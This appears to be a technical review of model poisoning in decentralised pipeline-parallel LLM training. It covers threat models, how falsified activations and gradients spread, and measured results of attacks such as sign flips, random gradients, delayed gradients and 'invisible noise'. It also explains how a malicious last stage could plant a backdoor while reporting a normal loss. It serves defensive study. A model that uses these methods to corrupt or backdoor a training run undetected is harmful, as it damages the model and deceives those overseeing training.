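# Model poisoning in model-parallel training: attacks and defences when a network is split across untrusted devices

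## How a network is divided between devices, and who is trusted

Model poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a neural network by someone who takes part in training it. Most research on the subject assumes that every participant holds a complete copy of the network. The largest language models no longer fit in the memory of one device, so their builders use model parallelism, in which the network is divided and each participant computes one part of it from numbers that another participant has sent. A dishonest participant can then damage parts of the model that it never holds, and defences designed for complete copies may not work. Such an attack is unlikely inside one company's datacentre, but it is a practical risk when the devices belong to strangers connected over the internet, as they have in several training runs since 2025.

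### One training step

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers, and each layer transforms the list using adjustable parameters called weights. One training step runs a batch of examples through the layers, computes a loss (a single number that measures how wrong the output is), finds how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

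Under data parallelism, every worker (a device and its operator) holds the whole model and carries out nearly all of this step alone, on its own share of the batch. It computes a weight gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to its parameters. The workers then average their weight gradients, usually by all-reduce, an operation that combines values from all workers and gives each of them the result, and each applies the same update. Each worker sends one kind of message, once per step, and all the workers' messages estimate the same quantity. Defenders can therefore use robust aggregation, which replaces the average with a rule, such as a median, that limits the effect of a dishonest minority.

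Pipeline parallelism cuts the sequence of layers into p consecutive groups, or stages, and places each stage on a different worker. If fₛ stands for the computation of stage s, the whole network is the composition

F = fₚ ∘ … ∘ f₁,

which means that stage 1 acts on the input, stage 2 acts on the output of stage 1, and so on to stage p. With θₛ for the weights of stage s and h₀ for the input, the forward half of a training step is

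hₛ = fₛ(hₛ₋₁; θₛ).

Each hₛ is an activation, the output that a stage sends forward. The last stage compares its output with the correct answer and computes the loss L. The backward half then begins. Let gₛ be the derivative of L with respect to hₛ₋₁. This is the activation gradient that stage s sends back to the stage before it. By the chain rule,

gₛ = (∂hₛ/∂hₛ₋₁)ᵀ gₛ₊₁,

and the weight gradient that stage s needs for its own update is

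(∂hₛ/∂θₛ)ᵀ gₛ₊₁.

The last stage gets its starting value, gₚ₊₁, directly from the loss. Every other stage takes gₛ₊₁ from its successor and hₛ₋₁ from its predecessor, and has no independent knowledge of either. An honest stage that receives false values will therefore compute a false update even if its own computation is correct.

The messages between stages are large and frequent. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe an 8.6-billion-parameter model in which a single text sequence of 4,096 tokens (words or fragments of words) produces 4,096 × 5,120 numbers at every boundary between stages, about 671 megabits before compression. A pipeline splits each batch into microbatches and sends them through one after another to keep all the stages busy, so these transfers happen many times within a training step.

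Large systems usually combine the two methods. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) writes dₛ for the number of replicas of stage s, which hold the same weights but process different data. If each of the p stages has d replicas, the workers form a p × d grid. Activations and their gradients travel along the pipeline, while weight gradients, or in some systems the weights themselves, travel only among the replicas of one stage. A malicious worker can corrupt what it sends forward, what it sends back, or what it contributes to its stage's average, and robust averaging acts only on the last of these. Some pipelines have no replicas. *Position* (Lu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) argues that most people who start a decentralised run have the resources for only one pipeline, so d is 1 and no two workers compute anything comparable.

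Engineers also divide models in other ways. Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside a layer, so several devices each compute part of one multiplication. The devices must combine their partial results within every layer, so Argonne National Laboratory's *pretraining llms* (2026) advises keeping this traffic inside one machine. Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many sub-networks ("experts") and a router sends each token to a few of them. Different devices hold different experts, and each token travels to the devices that hold the experts it needs. Sharded-parameter training, known as ZeRO or FSDP, resembles data parallelism in that every worker processes its own data through all the layers, but each worker stores only a slice of the parameters and fetches the rest from its peers as the computation reaches them.

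### Why people train with strangers

The case for pooling strangers' computers rests on scale and cost. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, compares volunteer computing with paid-for computing. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) in March 2020, against roughly 350 exaFLOPS for the processors that Meta alone planned to buy by the end of 2024. Bitcoin mining, which pays its participants, drew an estimated 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, while Meta's 350,000 processors would draw about 0.24 gigawatts. Long concludes that a decentralised project has to pay contributors, and proposes paying them in shares of the finished model. The comparison is suggestive at best. It shows how much hardware payment can attract, but mining involves no floating-point arithmetic,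 so it doesn't show how much of that hardware could train a network. Long also works for Pluralis, a company that builds such systems.

Pipeline parallelism makes it cheaper to take part in training. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the cost of joining Covenant-72B, a data-parallel run over the internet, at about $50 an hour per participant, because each must rent eight high-end processors to hold the full model. A participant who holds one stage can use a single older processor at $1.25 an hour. Pipeline parallelism also suits slow connections better as models grow. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling the width of the layers doubles the traffic across a stage boundary but quadruples the computation inside the stage, so a worker spends a smaller share of its time waiting for data.

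Home computers disconnect, and a fixed pipeline stops when it loses any one stage. *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), by Ryabinin and colleagues, introduced a remedy called stochastic wiring, which most later systems have adapted. Each stage is replicated across a changing pool of workers, and a microbatch has no fixed path through them. In the version that Avraham and colleagues use, a separate program called a trainer routes each microbatch. The trainer holds no weights and needs no graphics processor. It sends the microbatch to an available worker in the first stage, receives the activation, forwards it to a worker in the second stage, and so on through the last stage. It then sends the activation gradients back through the same workers in reverse order. Trainers favour workers that have been returning results quickly and skip those that fail to respond. A new worker downloads the current weights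 of its stage before it takes on work.

In a fixed grid, a malicious worker sits in one pipeline and handles that pipeline's data. Under SWARM's random routing, it receives microbatches from many trainers, and a faster machine receives more of them. If each of five stages had 16 workers, one of them malicious, and trainers chose among them uniformly, then 1 − (15/16)⁵, or about 28%, of microbatches would pass through at least one malicious worker. Every message passes through the trainers, so Dolatabadi and colleagues attach their verifier nodes, trusted machines that inspect the traffic between stages, to the trainers.

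### The open runs of 2025 and 2026

The runs below come from two organisations. Pluralis ran Node0 and later Pluralis-8B, the public run of the Agora system. Snewin describes Node0 in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*. Macrocosmos develops IOTA on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computation.

| Run | When | Model | Training text | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
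| Node0 | 2025, over three weeks | 7.5 billion parameters | 36 billion tokens | 303 active participants and over 1,700 consumer-grade processors; open to the public | Snewin |
| IOTA, first launch | June 2025 | 15 billion parameters (target), 5 stages | Failed almost at once | Open to the public | Cruz |
| Pluralis-8B | 14 May to 23 June 2026 | 8.6 billion parameters, 7 stages | 500 billion tokens | 330 contributor nodes, about 60 at a time; open for the five middle stages | Avraham and colleagues |
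| Orion-100B (IOTA) | 2026, about two days | 100 billion parameters, 16 stages | 1.1 billion tokens | 48 rented processors; closed to outsiders | Cruz |

Orion-100B is by far the largest of the four models, but Macrocosmos stopped training it early because of cost, and the run provides little evidence about security because no strangers took part. The first IOTA launch is more informative. Cruz attributes its collapse to "a combination of system overload and adversarial attacks", but doesn't describe the attacks or separate their effect from that of the overload. Macrocosmos then scaled back to a 1.5-billion-parameter test model for most of a year.

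The two Pluralis runs checked who joined and what software they ran. Snewin calls Node0's check of code integrity "a weak form of verification" and expects later systems to verify each stage's work. For Pluralis-8B, an admission service confirmed that a newcomer ran an unmodified copy of the client program, tested its hardware and connection, and issued a signed credential that the operator could decline to renew. None of these checks examines the numbers a worker sends after it is admitted. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no privileged channel for confirming that an admitted machine is doing its work, and must rely on what the machines report.

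### The standard threat model

This small literature has largely followed the threat model set out by Lu and colleagues, meaning their assumptions about what an attacker controls and knows. Any intermediate stage may be malicious, or "Byzantine" in the older vocabulary of distributed computing, which means that it may send any values. The attacker knows the whole training framework and most details of the run. It does not control the first and last stages, because they belong to the party that owns the training data and the labels (the correct answers against which the last stage computes the loss).

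Dolatabadi and colleagues keep the assumption that the first and last stages are honest, and adapt the other assumptions to a grid in which each stage has replicas. They assume that malicious workers make up less than half of the replicas in each stage, and at first that these workers do not collude, a restriction they later relax. They also trust the verifier nodes through which all messages pass. Requiring an honest majority in every stage is stricter than requiring one overall, because an attacker with a small share of all the machines could still hold most of one stage. In Pluralis-8B, one middle stage had four workers run by Pluralis and twelve run by contributors, so eight colluding contributor workers would have broken the assumption. Agora assigns newcomers to stages itself, which makes it harder for an attacker to concentrate workers in one stage. Someone with many machines could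 still do it, and some operators had more than one, since the run's 330 contributor nodes belonged to 176 operators.

The assumption that the first and last stages are trusted also matched practice in Pluralis-8B. Pluralis kept those stages on its own cloud machines mainly because they needed stable, fast hardware, not for security. However, in experiments on a smaller model, Avraham and colleagues found that storing the weights more compactly made the first stage about as light as a middle one, and they note that this could let contributors run it.

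Controlling the two ends of the network also does not necessarily keep the data secret from the middle stages. To save bandwidth, a stage in Agora subtracts a fixed embedding of each token (the list of numbers that represents it) before sending an activation, and the receiver adds it back. A worker in a middle stage therefore presumably knows which tokens it is processing, but it cannot change the text or the labels that the honest stages use.

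An attacker who held one of the ends could do that. This argument is inferred from the equations of the training step, with no measurements to support it. A malicious first stage could process a different text from the one it was given, for example by inserting a chosen phrase, and every later stage would train on the substitute. But it could not control the answer that the model learned to associate with the phrase. A malicious last stage could, because every activation gradient in the pipeline derives from the loss it computes. It could substitute a loss that rewards a response of the attacker's choosing, and the honest stages before it would correctly apply the chain rule to the wrong objective. It could also report a healthy loss while doing so, which matters because in Agora the trainers learn the loss from the last stage. Honest replicas of the last stage would dilute the effect, since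 they would still compute the true loss for the microbatches that reached them, but there would be no such dilution if the last stage had only one replica.

### What an attacker wants

Lu and colleagues divide poisoning by its aim. A disruption attack, which they call untargeted, makes the model worse overall or prevents it from learning. A targeted attack adds a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. They treat the theft of private training data as a separate problem. Their experiments cover disruption. They base their reasoning about backdoors on earlier work in which researchers implanted them without access to the original training data.

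An attacker who wants to disrupt training has to do enough harm before someone traces it, because the disruption eventually shows in the loss. But a backdoor succeeds only if the model performs normally on ordinary inputs, so an attacker planting one has a strong incentive to keep the loss curve looking normal.

Payment adds a motive unrelated to the model's behaviour. A free-rider wants the reward without doing the computation. Long regards this as a core problem for any system that pays by contribution, because faking the work is cheaper than doing it, and Snewin gives the example of a worker that submits random gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues include similar shortcuts in their list of attacks, such as sending a constant vector in place of a computed one and resending old values. Crude fakes can harm training as much as sabotage does, even though a free-rider paid in shares of the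 model would prefer it to turn out well. Occasional checks may be enough to deter a free-rider, who should stop once the expected penalty exceeds the saving, but a saboteur or someone planting a backdoor may be willing to lose the reward, and even the machine's place in the run, for a few successful steps.

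## How one corrupted message spreads through a divided network

A malicious stage can falsify the activation it sends forward, the activation gradient it sends back, and its own weights. Lu and colleagues study simple versions of the first two attacks. In the forward attack, a stage reverses the sign of every number in its activation. In the backward attack, it replaces the activation gradient with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Lu and colleagues argue that an honest stage cannot treat even an all-zero activation as proof of tampering.

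### How far each falsification reaches

The chain rule determines which stages a false message affects. Let Jₛ = ∂hₛ/∂hₛ₋₁, the matrix that describes how the output of stage s responds to small changes in its input. Suppose that stage s sends hₛ + δ instead of hₛ. To a first approximation, the output of a later stage k shifts by

Jₖ Jₖ₋₁ ⋯ Jₛ₊₁ δ.

The error travels on to the last stage, where it changes the loss and also gₚ₊₁, the derivative that starts the backward half of the step. The weight gradient of any stage k is

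(∂hₖ/∂θₖ)ᵀ Jₖ₊₁ᵀ ⋯ Jₚᵀ gₚ₊₁,

so in general it changes at every stage. That includes the stages before the attacker, even though they computed their activations correctly.

A false activation gradient affects fewer stages. By the time stage s sends back gₛ + ε, the network has already produced its activations and its loss, so neither changes in that step. The weight gradient of an earlier stage k changes by exactly

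(∂hₖ/∂θₖ)ᵀ Jₖ₊₁ᵀ ⋯ Jₛ₋₁ᵀ ε,

and stage s and all later stages still obtain correct weight gradients. In a seven-stage pipeline, a false activation from stage 2 alters the weight gradients of all seven stages, while a false activation gradient from stage 2 alters only those of stage 1. The difference is smaller near the end of the pipeline, since a false activation gradient from stage 6 reaches five stages.

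A stage that replaces θₛ with other weights alters both kinds of message, because its activation and the Jₛ it uses in the backward half depend on those weights. The two messages are still consistent with each other, as they would be if an honest stage held the same weights. If the stage has only one worker, nobody else has a copy of the weights, and the altered ones become part of the finished model. If the stage has replicas, the altered copy differs from the others, and the alteration reaches them only through the stage's averaging.

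### An example with three weights

In this example, three stages each multiply their input by a single weight. The weights and the input to stage 1 are all 1, the target is 2, and the loss is ½(y − 2)², where y is the output of stage 3. The table gives the result when stage 2 is honest and when it misbehaves in each of three ways.

| Stage 2's behaviour | Output | Loss | Weight gradient, stage 1 | Weight gradient, stage 2 | Weight gradient, stage 3 |
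|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Flips the activation it sends forward | −1 | 4.5 | −3 | −3 | +3 |
| Flips the activation gradient it sends back | 1 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sets its own weight to −1 | −1 | 4.5 | +3 | −3 | +3 |

When stage 2 flips its activation, stage 3 receives −1 and outputs −1. The derivative of the loss is then −3 instead of −1. Stage 3 multiplies this by its false input and gets a weight gradient of +3. It sends −3 back, and stages 1 and 2 each compute a weight gradient of −3. A training step moves each weight against its gradient, so stages 1 and 2 raise their weights three times as much as they should, and stage 3 lowers its weight when it should raise it.

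When stage 2 flips only the activation gradient, the error is confined to stage 1, which lowers its weight. The loss stays at 0.5, so anyone watching it would see nothing unusual until a later step.

Suppose instead that eight workers each hold all three weights and process the same example, and one flips the sign of its weight gradients. The average is (−7 + 1)/8 = −0.75 for every weight, so the update is smaller than it should be but points in the right direction. A worker that sent a large enough number could still reverse the sign of a plain average.

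Part of this protection comes from having eight copies, so a pipeline with eight replicas of each stage would have it too. If one replica of stage 2 flipped its activation, the averages for the three stages would be −1.25, −1.25 and −0.5, which all have the correct sign. But in the pipeline, an honest worker produces the false weight gradient of +3 in stage 3's average, so excluding the attacker from stage 2's average does not protect stage 3.

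Because the replicas of a stage share one averaged update, a false activation in one pipeline also changes the weights in all the others. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a grid of 16 stages with eight replicas each. In that grid, one false activation can alter the weights on all 128 workers in a single step, including the trusted workers at both ends.

### Why an honest worker can look guilty

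In the example with eight replicas and a flipped activation, seven of stage 3's workers compute a weight gradient of −1, and the eighth, which is honest, computes +3. The attacker in stage 2 computes −3, while its peers compute −1. A defender who compared weight gradients within each stage would therefore find that the honest worker differs from its peers by 4 and the attacker by only 2. If the attacker flips the activation gradient instead, its own weight gradient is correct, and the only outlier is an honest worker in stage 1.

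Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect. An error may be too small to notice where it enters the network, then grow as it passes through later layers and first cross a detection threshold at an honest worker several stages on. The same can happen in the backward pass. To avoid false accusations, their verifier nodes tell the verifiers at other stages which batches are already tainted. SWARM's random routing would presumably cast suspicion on more workers, because trainers would pass an attacker's false activations to many workers in the next stage.

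To estimate how much an error grows, Dolatabadi and colleagues derive an amplification factor. If one of d replicas of stage s adds an error δ to its activation, they bound the change in that stage's averaged weight gradient by (Gₛ/d)‖δ‖, where

Gₛ = aₛ · bₛ₊₁ · bₛ₊₂ ⋯ bₚ.

Here aₛ is the largest change in stage s's output per unit change in its weights, and each b is the largest change in a later stage's output per unit change in its input. They infer that early stages are typically the most vulnerable, because their errors are multiplied by more factors. This inference holds only if the factors are mostly greater than 1, since factors below 1 would shrink the error.

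The formula can also understate the damage because it counts each later stage once, although the error passes through those stages twice, first as a false activation on the way to the loss and then as a changed loss derivative on the way back. Suppose stage 3 in the example had a weight of 2. Flipping stage 2's activation would change stage 2's weight gradient from 0 to −8, while the formula gives a maximum change of 4. The derivation leaves this out by assuming that the error affects the returning gradient through a single pass. Gₛ is therefore more useful as a rough guide to which stages need watching than as a guaranteed limit on the damage.

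### How honest workers store the damage

A false message lasts for one step, but the honest workers that receive it use it to update their weights, so its effect persists. In the three-weight example, a single flipped activation does little harm. The network starts with an output of 1, and an honest step with a learning rate of 0.1 would raise this to 1.33. With the flipped activation, the same step changes the weights to 1.3, 1.3 and 0.7, and the network would then output 1.18 without further flipping.

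If stage 2 instead flips its activation at every step, stage 3 learns to undo the flip. Its weight turns negative at the third update, and the output then approaches the target of 2. The loss falls towards zero, but removing the attacker then would not repair the network, because the same weights would produce an output close to −2. An attacker who flipped only some batches would prevent this adaptation, since no single weight suits both signs.

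The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also stores information about past gradients. AdamW, which Dolatabadi and colleagues used, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. The first sets the direction of the step, and AdamW divides it by the square root of the second. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) uses common decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999 for these averages. At those rates, a false gradient's contribution to the first average halves in about seven steps, and its contribution to the second halves in about 700.

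If a weight's gradient is normally 1 and it receives a single false gradient of 100, AdamW limits the immediate step to about three times its usual size but repeats part of the error over the next few dozen steps. The false gradient also inflates AdamW's running average of squared gradients, which then shrinks the weight's updates to about a third of their normal size. Full recovery takes several thousand steps.

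Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient when its length exceeds a limit. This reduces the size of such an error but cannot correct its direction. In the example, clipping (−3, −3, +3) to the length of the honest gradient gives (−1, −1, +1), so stage 3 still moves the wrong way.

Altenbernd and colleagues provide some evidence that weights can change without a visible effect on the loss. They studied hardware faults rather than attackers, flipping bits in the matrix multiplications of a language model as it trained on one processor. They fixed every random choice, so any difference from the fault-free baseline had to come from the faults. In a 60-million-parameter model trained for 1,000 steps, every faulty run drifted away from the baseline weights, though most ended with a normal loss. The size of the drift did not reliably predict the loss. A normal loss is therefore weak evidence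 that honest workers' weights are unaffected, but altered weights do not always mean a worse model.

### Whether false activations do more harm than false gradients

Dolatabadi and colleagues give two reasons why an attack on activations may be more effective than the same attack on activation gradients. First, activations are orders of magnitude larger than their gradients, so an attacker who modifies them can introduce a larger error. Second, a false activation affects more of the network, which follows from the chain rule.

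Averaging seems a likelier explanation than gradient size for why sign flips do less damage in the backward direction. Malicious workers were a minority in each stage, and a few reversed gradients among many honest ones leave the average pointing the right way, as in the example. The small size of the gradients is a less convincing explanation, because reversing a gradient's sign reverses its contribution to every earlier weight gradient, however small the numbers are.

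An attacker can also send numbers much larger than a real gradient. In Dolatabadi and colleagues' undefended runs on one dataset, corrupting activations did more damage than corrupting gradients in eight of twelve matched attacks. Corrupting gradients did more damage in the other four, which were sending all ones, sending random values, adding noise and resending old values. All ones and standard random values have a typical size of about 1, which would be far larger than a genuine activation gradient but is less extreme for an activation.

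Studies of hardware faults find that errors in the backward pass do more harm than errors in the forward pass. Altenbernd and colleagues saw measurable effects on the final loss almost only when they injected faults in the backward pass. In some of these runs, the length of the gradient rose from its normal value of about 2 to between 100 and 10¹⁹. Faults in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances.

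*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains why random bit flips are so damaging to gradients. Computers store a number's scale in exponent bits, and flipping exponent bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ. For j = 4, the factor is 65,536. Small numbers have more exponent bits at 0, so a random flip is more likely to enlarge them. These faults therefore resemble an attack that hugely inflates a gradient, not one that reverses its sign. Which of the two channels is more dangerous depends on how large the false value is relative to the true one.

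### What residual connections and normalisation do to the error

The architecture of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, also affects how far an error travels. Most large language models build each layer from two components, attention and a feed-forward network, and each component computes

x + B(N(x)).

Here x is the list of numbers for one token, N is a normalisation that rescales the list to a standard size, and B is the component. The added x is the residual connection, which carries the input forward unchanged. The claims in the next three paragraphs are deductions from this formula, not measurements.

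Suppose an attacker multiplies its activation by 100. Normalisation removes the factor, so the next component computes exactly what it would have otherwise. But the residual connection still carries the enlarged activation, so the component's output is a hundredth of its usual size relative to the activation it is added to. The contributions of later components shrink similarly. A final normalisation restores the overall size before the output, and the network behaves roughly as if it had ended at the attacker's stage. In the backward pass, the final normalisation also divides the activation gradients by about 100, so the main effect of enlarging an activation is that the network learns very little from the batch.

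Normalisation offers no such protection against a flipped sign, because N(−x) = −N(x). In models like Llama, whose layers have no added constants, attention does not correct the flip either. Attention sets how much each token draws on the others by multiplying lists of numbers called queries and keys. Both change sign, so their products stay the same, but the information that the tokens exchange also changes sign. The first attention component after the attacker therefore outputs the correct result with its sign flipped. The feed-forward network doesn't treat positive and negative inputs symmetrically, so its output differs from the correct one by more than a sign, and later components receive inputs unlike any that honest training produces.

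The backward pass has no equivalent of this rescaling. The gradients each stage computes are proportional to the activation gradient it receives, so doubling that gradient doubles every weight gradient in earlier layers that depends on it. Residual connections also carry the gradient back through the layers without shrinking it. This may partly explain why faults in the backward pass are so damaging.

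Xia and colleagues tested how errors pass through such layers in two small transformers, with 124 million and 135 million parameters. In 1% of training steps, they corrupted 100,000 numbers in the output of one component. Most errors in the forward pass entered the residual connection at full size and caused a large jump in the loss. The jump then faded, which they attribute to normalisation and to later updates from clean steps. Corrupted queries and keys barely disturbed the loss at first, because the attention calculation hid most of the error, but they caused the largest increase in loss by the end of training.

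The faults were random, but an attacker could choose values that do more harm or are harder to notice. A malicious stage controls all computation in its own layers, so it could tamper with queries and keys and then send on an activation that looks almost normal. Xia and colleagues conclude that watching the loss or the size of activations can miss such errors, and their defence computes the queries and keys twice.

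## Attacks that stop the model from learning

Two studies have measured how unchecked false messages affect a language model. Lu and colleagues attacked a single pipeline, where no other worker could dilute the false values, while Dolatabadi and colleagues attacked a grid with eight replicas of every stage. In both settings an attacker could reduce the model to near-useless guessing, but some attacks did little harm. Several of Lu and colleagues' attacked models scored better than the unattacked ones.

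### One pipeline with a malicious stage

Lu and colleagues took published models that could already predict text and trained them further, which is called fine-tuning. They divided each model among six machines and ran their sign-flip and random-gradient attacks from one intermediate stage at a time. An earlier version of the study, *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (Lu, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), defines the attack rate as the share of training steps under attack.

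The table gives the perplexity of OPT-350M (350 million parameters) and GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters). Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 30 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

| Model and text | No attack | Flipped activations, rate 0.3 | Flipped activations, rate 0.7 | Random gradients, rate 0.3 | Random gradients, rate 0.7 |
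|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, WikiText-2 | 29.77 | 24.82 | 52.37 | 27.73 | 2,128.31 |
| OPT-350M, arXiv abstracts | 22.61 | 20.90 | 1,383.81 | 56.14 | 1,384.22 |
| OPT-350M, OpenWebText | 41.38 | 38.30 | 3,578.41 | 355.31 | 3,584.42 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 40.05 | 56.43 | 2,503.65 | 25.45 | 788.40 |
| GPT-2, arXiv abstracts | 35.34 | 28.89 | 843.38 | 23.42 | 275.40 |
| GPT-2, OpenWebText | 53.41 | 988.80 | 3,226.01 | 104.87 | 2,064.69 |

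At the higher attack rate, perplexity rose at least tenfold in ten of the twelve runs. The largest rise was about 87-fold, although Lu and colleagues write that it exceeded 200-fold. These models could already predict text before the attack began, so the attacker destroyed that ability as well as preventing them from improving.

Lu and colleagues also flipped activations at a rate of 0.5, as an undefended baseline for testing their defence. Perplexity rose 5-fold to 86-fold across four models. In the largest, the 7-billion-parameter BLOOM, it rose from 59 to 818 on arXiv abstracts and from 103 to 3,077 on OpenWebText. For OPT-350M on OpenWebText, nearly all the increase came between rates of 0.3 and 0.5, where perplexity rose from 38 to 3,564. GPT-2's perplexity on arXiv abstracts rose more gradually, from 29 to 185 and then to 843 at a rate of 0.7.

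Lu and colleagues chose flipped activations for that test because they considered them more damaging than random gradients. Their results support this only for GPT-2, where flipped activations did more harm in all six comparisons. Random gradients did more harm to OPT-350M in all six, though two were almost ties. Two models are too few to show which attack is worse in general.

At a rate of 0.7, the two attacks left OPT-350M with almost the same perplexity on arXiv abstracts, and they also nearly tied on OpenWebText. Because the attacks are so different, the final perplexity probably depends more on the text than on the attack. The model may have stopped using context and predicted each token from how common it is overall, but nobody has tested this.

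### Why some attacked models beat the clean ones

At the lower attack rate, seven of the twelve attacked models had a lower perplexity than the clean model. Lu and colleagues say that honest steps could repair the damage because they outnumbered false ones. They add that the clean models may have overfitted, meaning that they learned the details of their training text at the expense of predicting new text. In the 2023 version, they also note that no run used dropout, which limits overfitting by randomly switching off parts of the network during training. They left it out because their defence compares duplicate layers, which must produce identical outputs.

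Repair alone could at best make an attacked model as good as the clean one, so something else must explain why it did better. Overfitting in the clean model is a reasonable explanation, since false steps would slow memorisation. But Lu and colleagues did not test this with a clean run that used dropout or stopped earlier, either of which would have helped settle the question. They also don't report how the published models scored before fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the clean runs improved them at all.

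If the clean models did overfit, they are a poor baseline, and the harm is greater than the table suggests. With flipped activations at a rate of 0.3, GPT-2's perplexity on WikiText-2 was 41% above the clean model's. But it was more than double the 25.45 that GPT-2 reached under the other attack, so a much better score was possible. The lower rate is not reliably harmless either, because the same attack raised GPT-2's perplexity on OpenWebText from 53 to 989.

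### Seven ways to falsify a message

Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks. In the table, x is the true activation or activation gradient, x̂ is what the attacker sends, and N(0, I) is a list of independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Versions tested |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | x̂ = c | All zeros; all ones |
| Random value | x̂ ~ N(0, I) | One |
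| Scaling | x̂ = αx | α = −1, which flips every sign |
| Random sign | x with each number's sign flipped with probability p | p = 1%, 10%, 30% |
| Bias addition | x̂ = x + ε, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I) | One |
| Delay | x̂ₜ = xₜ₋ₖ, the value from k steps earlier | k = 100 |
| Invisible noise | x̂ = μ + z(σ ⊙ ε), where ε ~ N(0, I) | q = 90%, 95%, 99% |

In the invisible noise attack, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true values, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The factor z = √2 · erfinv(2q − 1), where erfinv is the inverse error function, is the q-quantile of the standard normal distribution. It is about 1.28, 1.64 and 2.33 for the three versions. The list includes both of Lu and colleagues' attacks, as scaling applied to activations and random values applied to gradients.

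Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Llama-3 model from scratch for 5,000 steps on C4, a collection of web text. The simulated grid had 128 workers, eight in each of 16 stages, and all of them were honest for the first 1,000 steps. After that, two workers in each stage were malicious, except in the first stage and the last two, and a quarter of the malicious workers were active at once.

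Attackers started in groups of six, about 5% of all workers. If six attackers are scattered at random among eight pipelines, about 55% of each batch passes through at least one of them, since 1 − (7/8)⁶ ≈ 0.55.

### What the seven attacks did

The table gives the final validation loss, measured on text held out from training, with no defence running. Without an attack, the loss was 3.821, a perplexity of about 46.

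| Attack | Loss when applied to activations | Loss when applied to activation gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, zeros | 11.761 | 3.942 |
| Constant, ones | 7.778 | 10.630 |
| Random value | 7.778 | 9.595 |
| Scaling, α = −1 | 4.109 | 3.893 |
| Random sign, 1% | 4.670 | 3.982 |
| Random sign, 10% | 4.619 | 3.994 |
| Random sign, 30% | 4.567 | 3.933 |
| Delay, 100 steps | 7.675 | 10.157 |
| Bias addition | 3.892 | 10.813 |
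| Invisible noise, 90% | 7.675 | 4.218 |
| Invisible noise, 95% | 7.677 | 4.174 |
| Invisible noise, 99% | 7.682 | 4.176 |

Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that attacks on activations are as threatening as attacks on gradients but have been neglected in research on malicious workers. Their results support the comparison, but also show that the damage depends heavily on what the attacker sends.

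The loss of 11.761 is almost exactly what a model would have if it gave every token the same probability. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, and the natural logarithm of 128,256 is 11.762. Zero activations lead to this loss because Llama's layers have no added constants. A component that receives zeros outputs zeros, so the network ends by giving every token the same score.

If attackers were also active during validation, the losses in the activation column would partly reflect tampering during validation, which would raise the loss even if the weights were undamaged. The losses in the gradient column must come from damaged weights, because validation involves no backward pass.

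Six other activation attacks ended with a loss between 7.675 and 7.778, a perplexity of roughly 2,200. They differ in the size and pattern of the false values, but all replace the true activation with something unrelated to the current text. The honest last stages could still learn which tokens are common, but they would have little context for their predictions. The same explanation was suggested above for OPT-350M, and it is untested in both cases.

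For gradients, the size of the false values matters more. If an attacker sends back zeros, the chain rule makes the weight gradient zero at every earlier stage in that pipeline. Those stages learn nothing from the affected data, but they aren't pushed in a wrong direction either, and the loss rose only to 3.942. It rose to about 4.2 with invisible noise, which is scaled to the true gradient, and to 9.595 with standard normal noise, which is far larger than a true gradient.

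Large false gradients led to a higher loss than the activation attacks that removed the context, and the reason is less obvious. The last stages still received correct activation gradients, so they should at least have learned which tokens are common. Gradient clipping may be responsible. Dolatabadi and colleagues limited the gradient's length to 1. If they applied this limit to the whole model at once, a huge false gradient in the early stages would have shrunk the correct gradients in the late stages to almost nothing.

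Under the delay attack, in which a worker resends a gradient from 100 steps earlier, the loss reached 10.157 on C4 and 11.508 on OpenWebText, the highest of any gradient attack. The gradient's size doesn't readily explain this, since it was presumably ordinary when the worker first computed it. Resending it pairs the errors for one text with the activations for another, which should make it useless but not especially destructive.

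It is also surprising that flipping 1% of an activation's signs did more damage than flipping all of them. A complete flip preserves all the information in the activation, whereas random flips lose some of it. But this doesn't explain why flipping 30% of the signs did slightly less harm than flipping 1% on all three datasets that Dolatabadi and colleagues used.

Repeating the tests on FineWeb and OpenWebText changed the losses by less than 0.4, except with delayed gradients. This partly makes up for the lack of repeated undefended runs on the same dataset. The bigger limitation is that the model was still early in training. In 5,000 steps it processed about 490 million tokens, fewer than one per parameter. Dolatabadi and colleagues also ran attacks for 30,000 steps, but only with their defence on.

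A more realistic experiment used 128 rented cloud machines and SWARM's random routing. In most stages, three of every eight workers were malicious, using a mixture of attacks. Training broke down without a defence. Dolatabadi and colleagues also found that some attacks did damage within a few steps, which they give as a reason not to rely on occasional random checks.

### Which attacks save the attacker work

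A free-rider could send a constant or random values, since this requires no computation. Scaling, random signs and bias addition would save it no work, because the worker must compute the correct answer before altering it.

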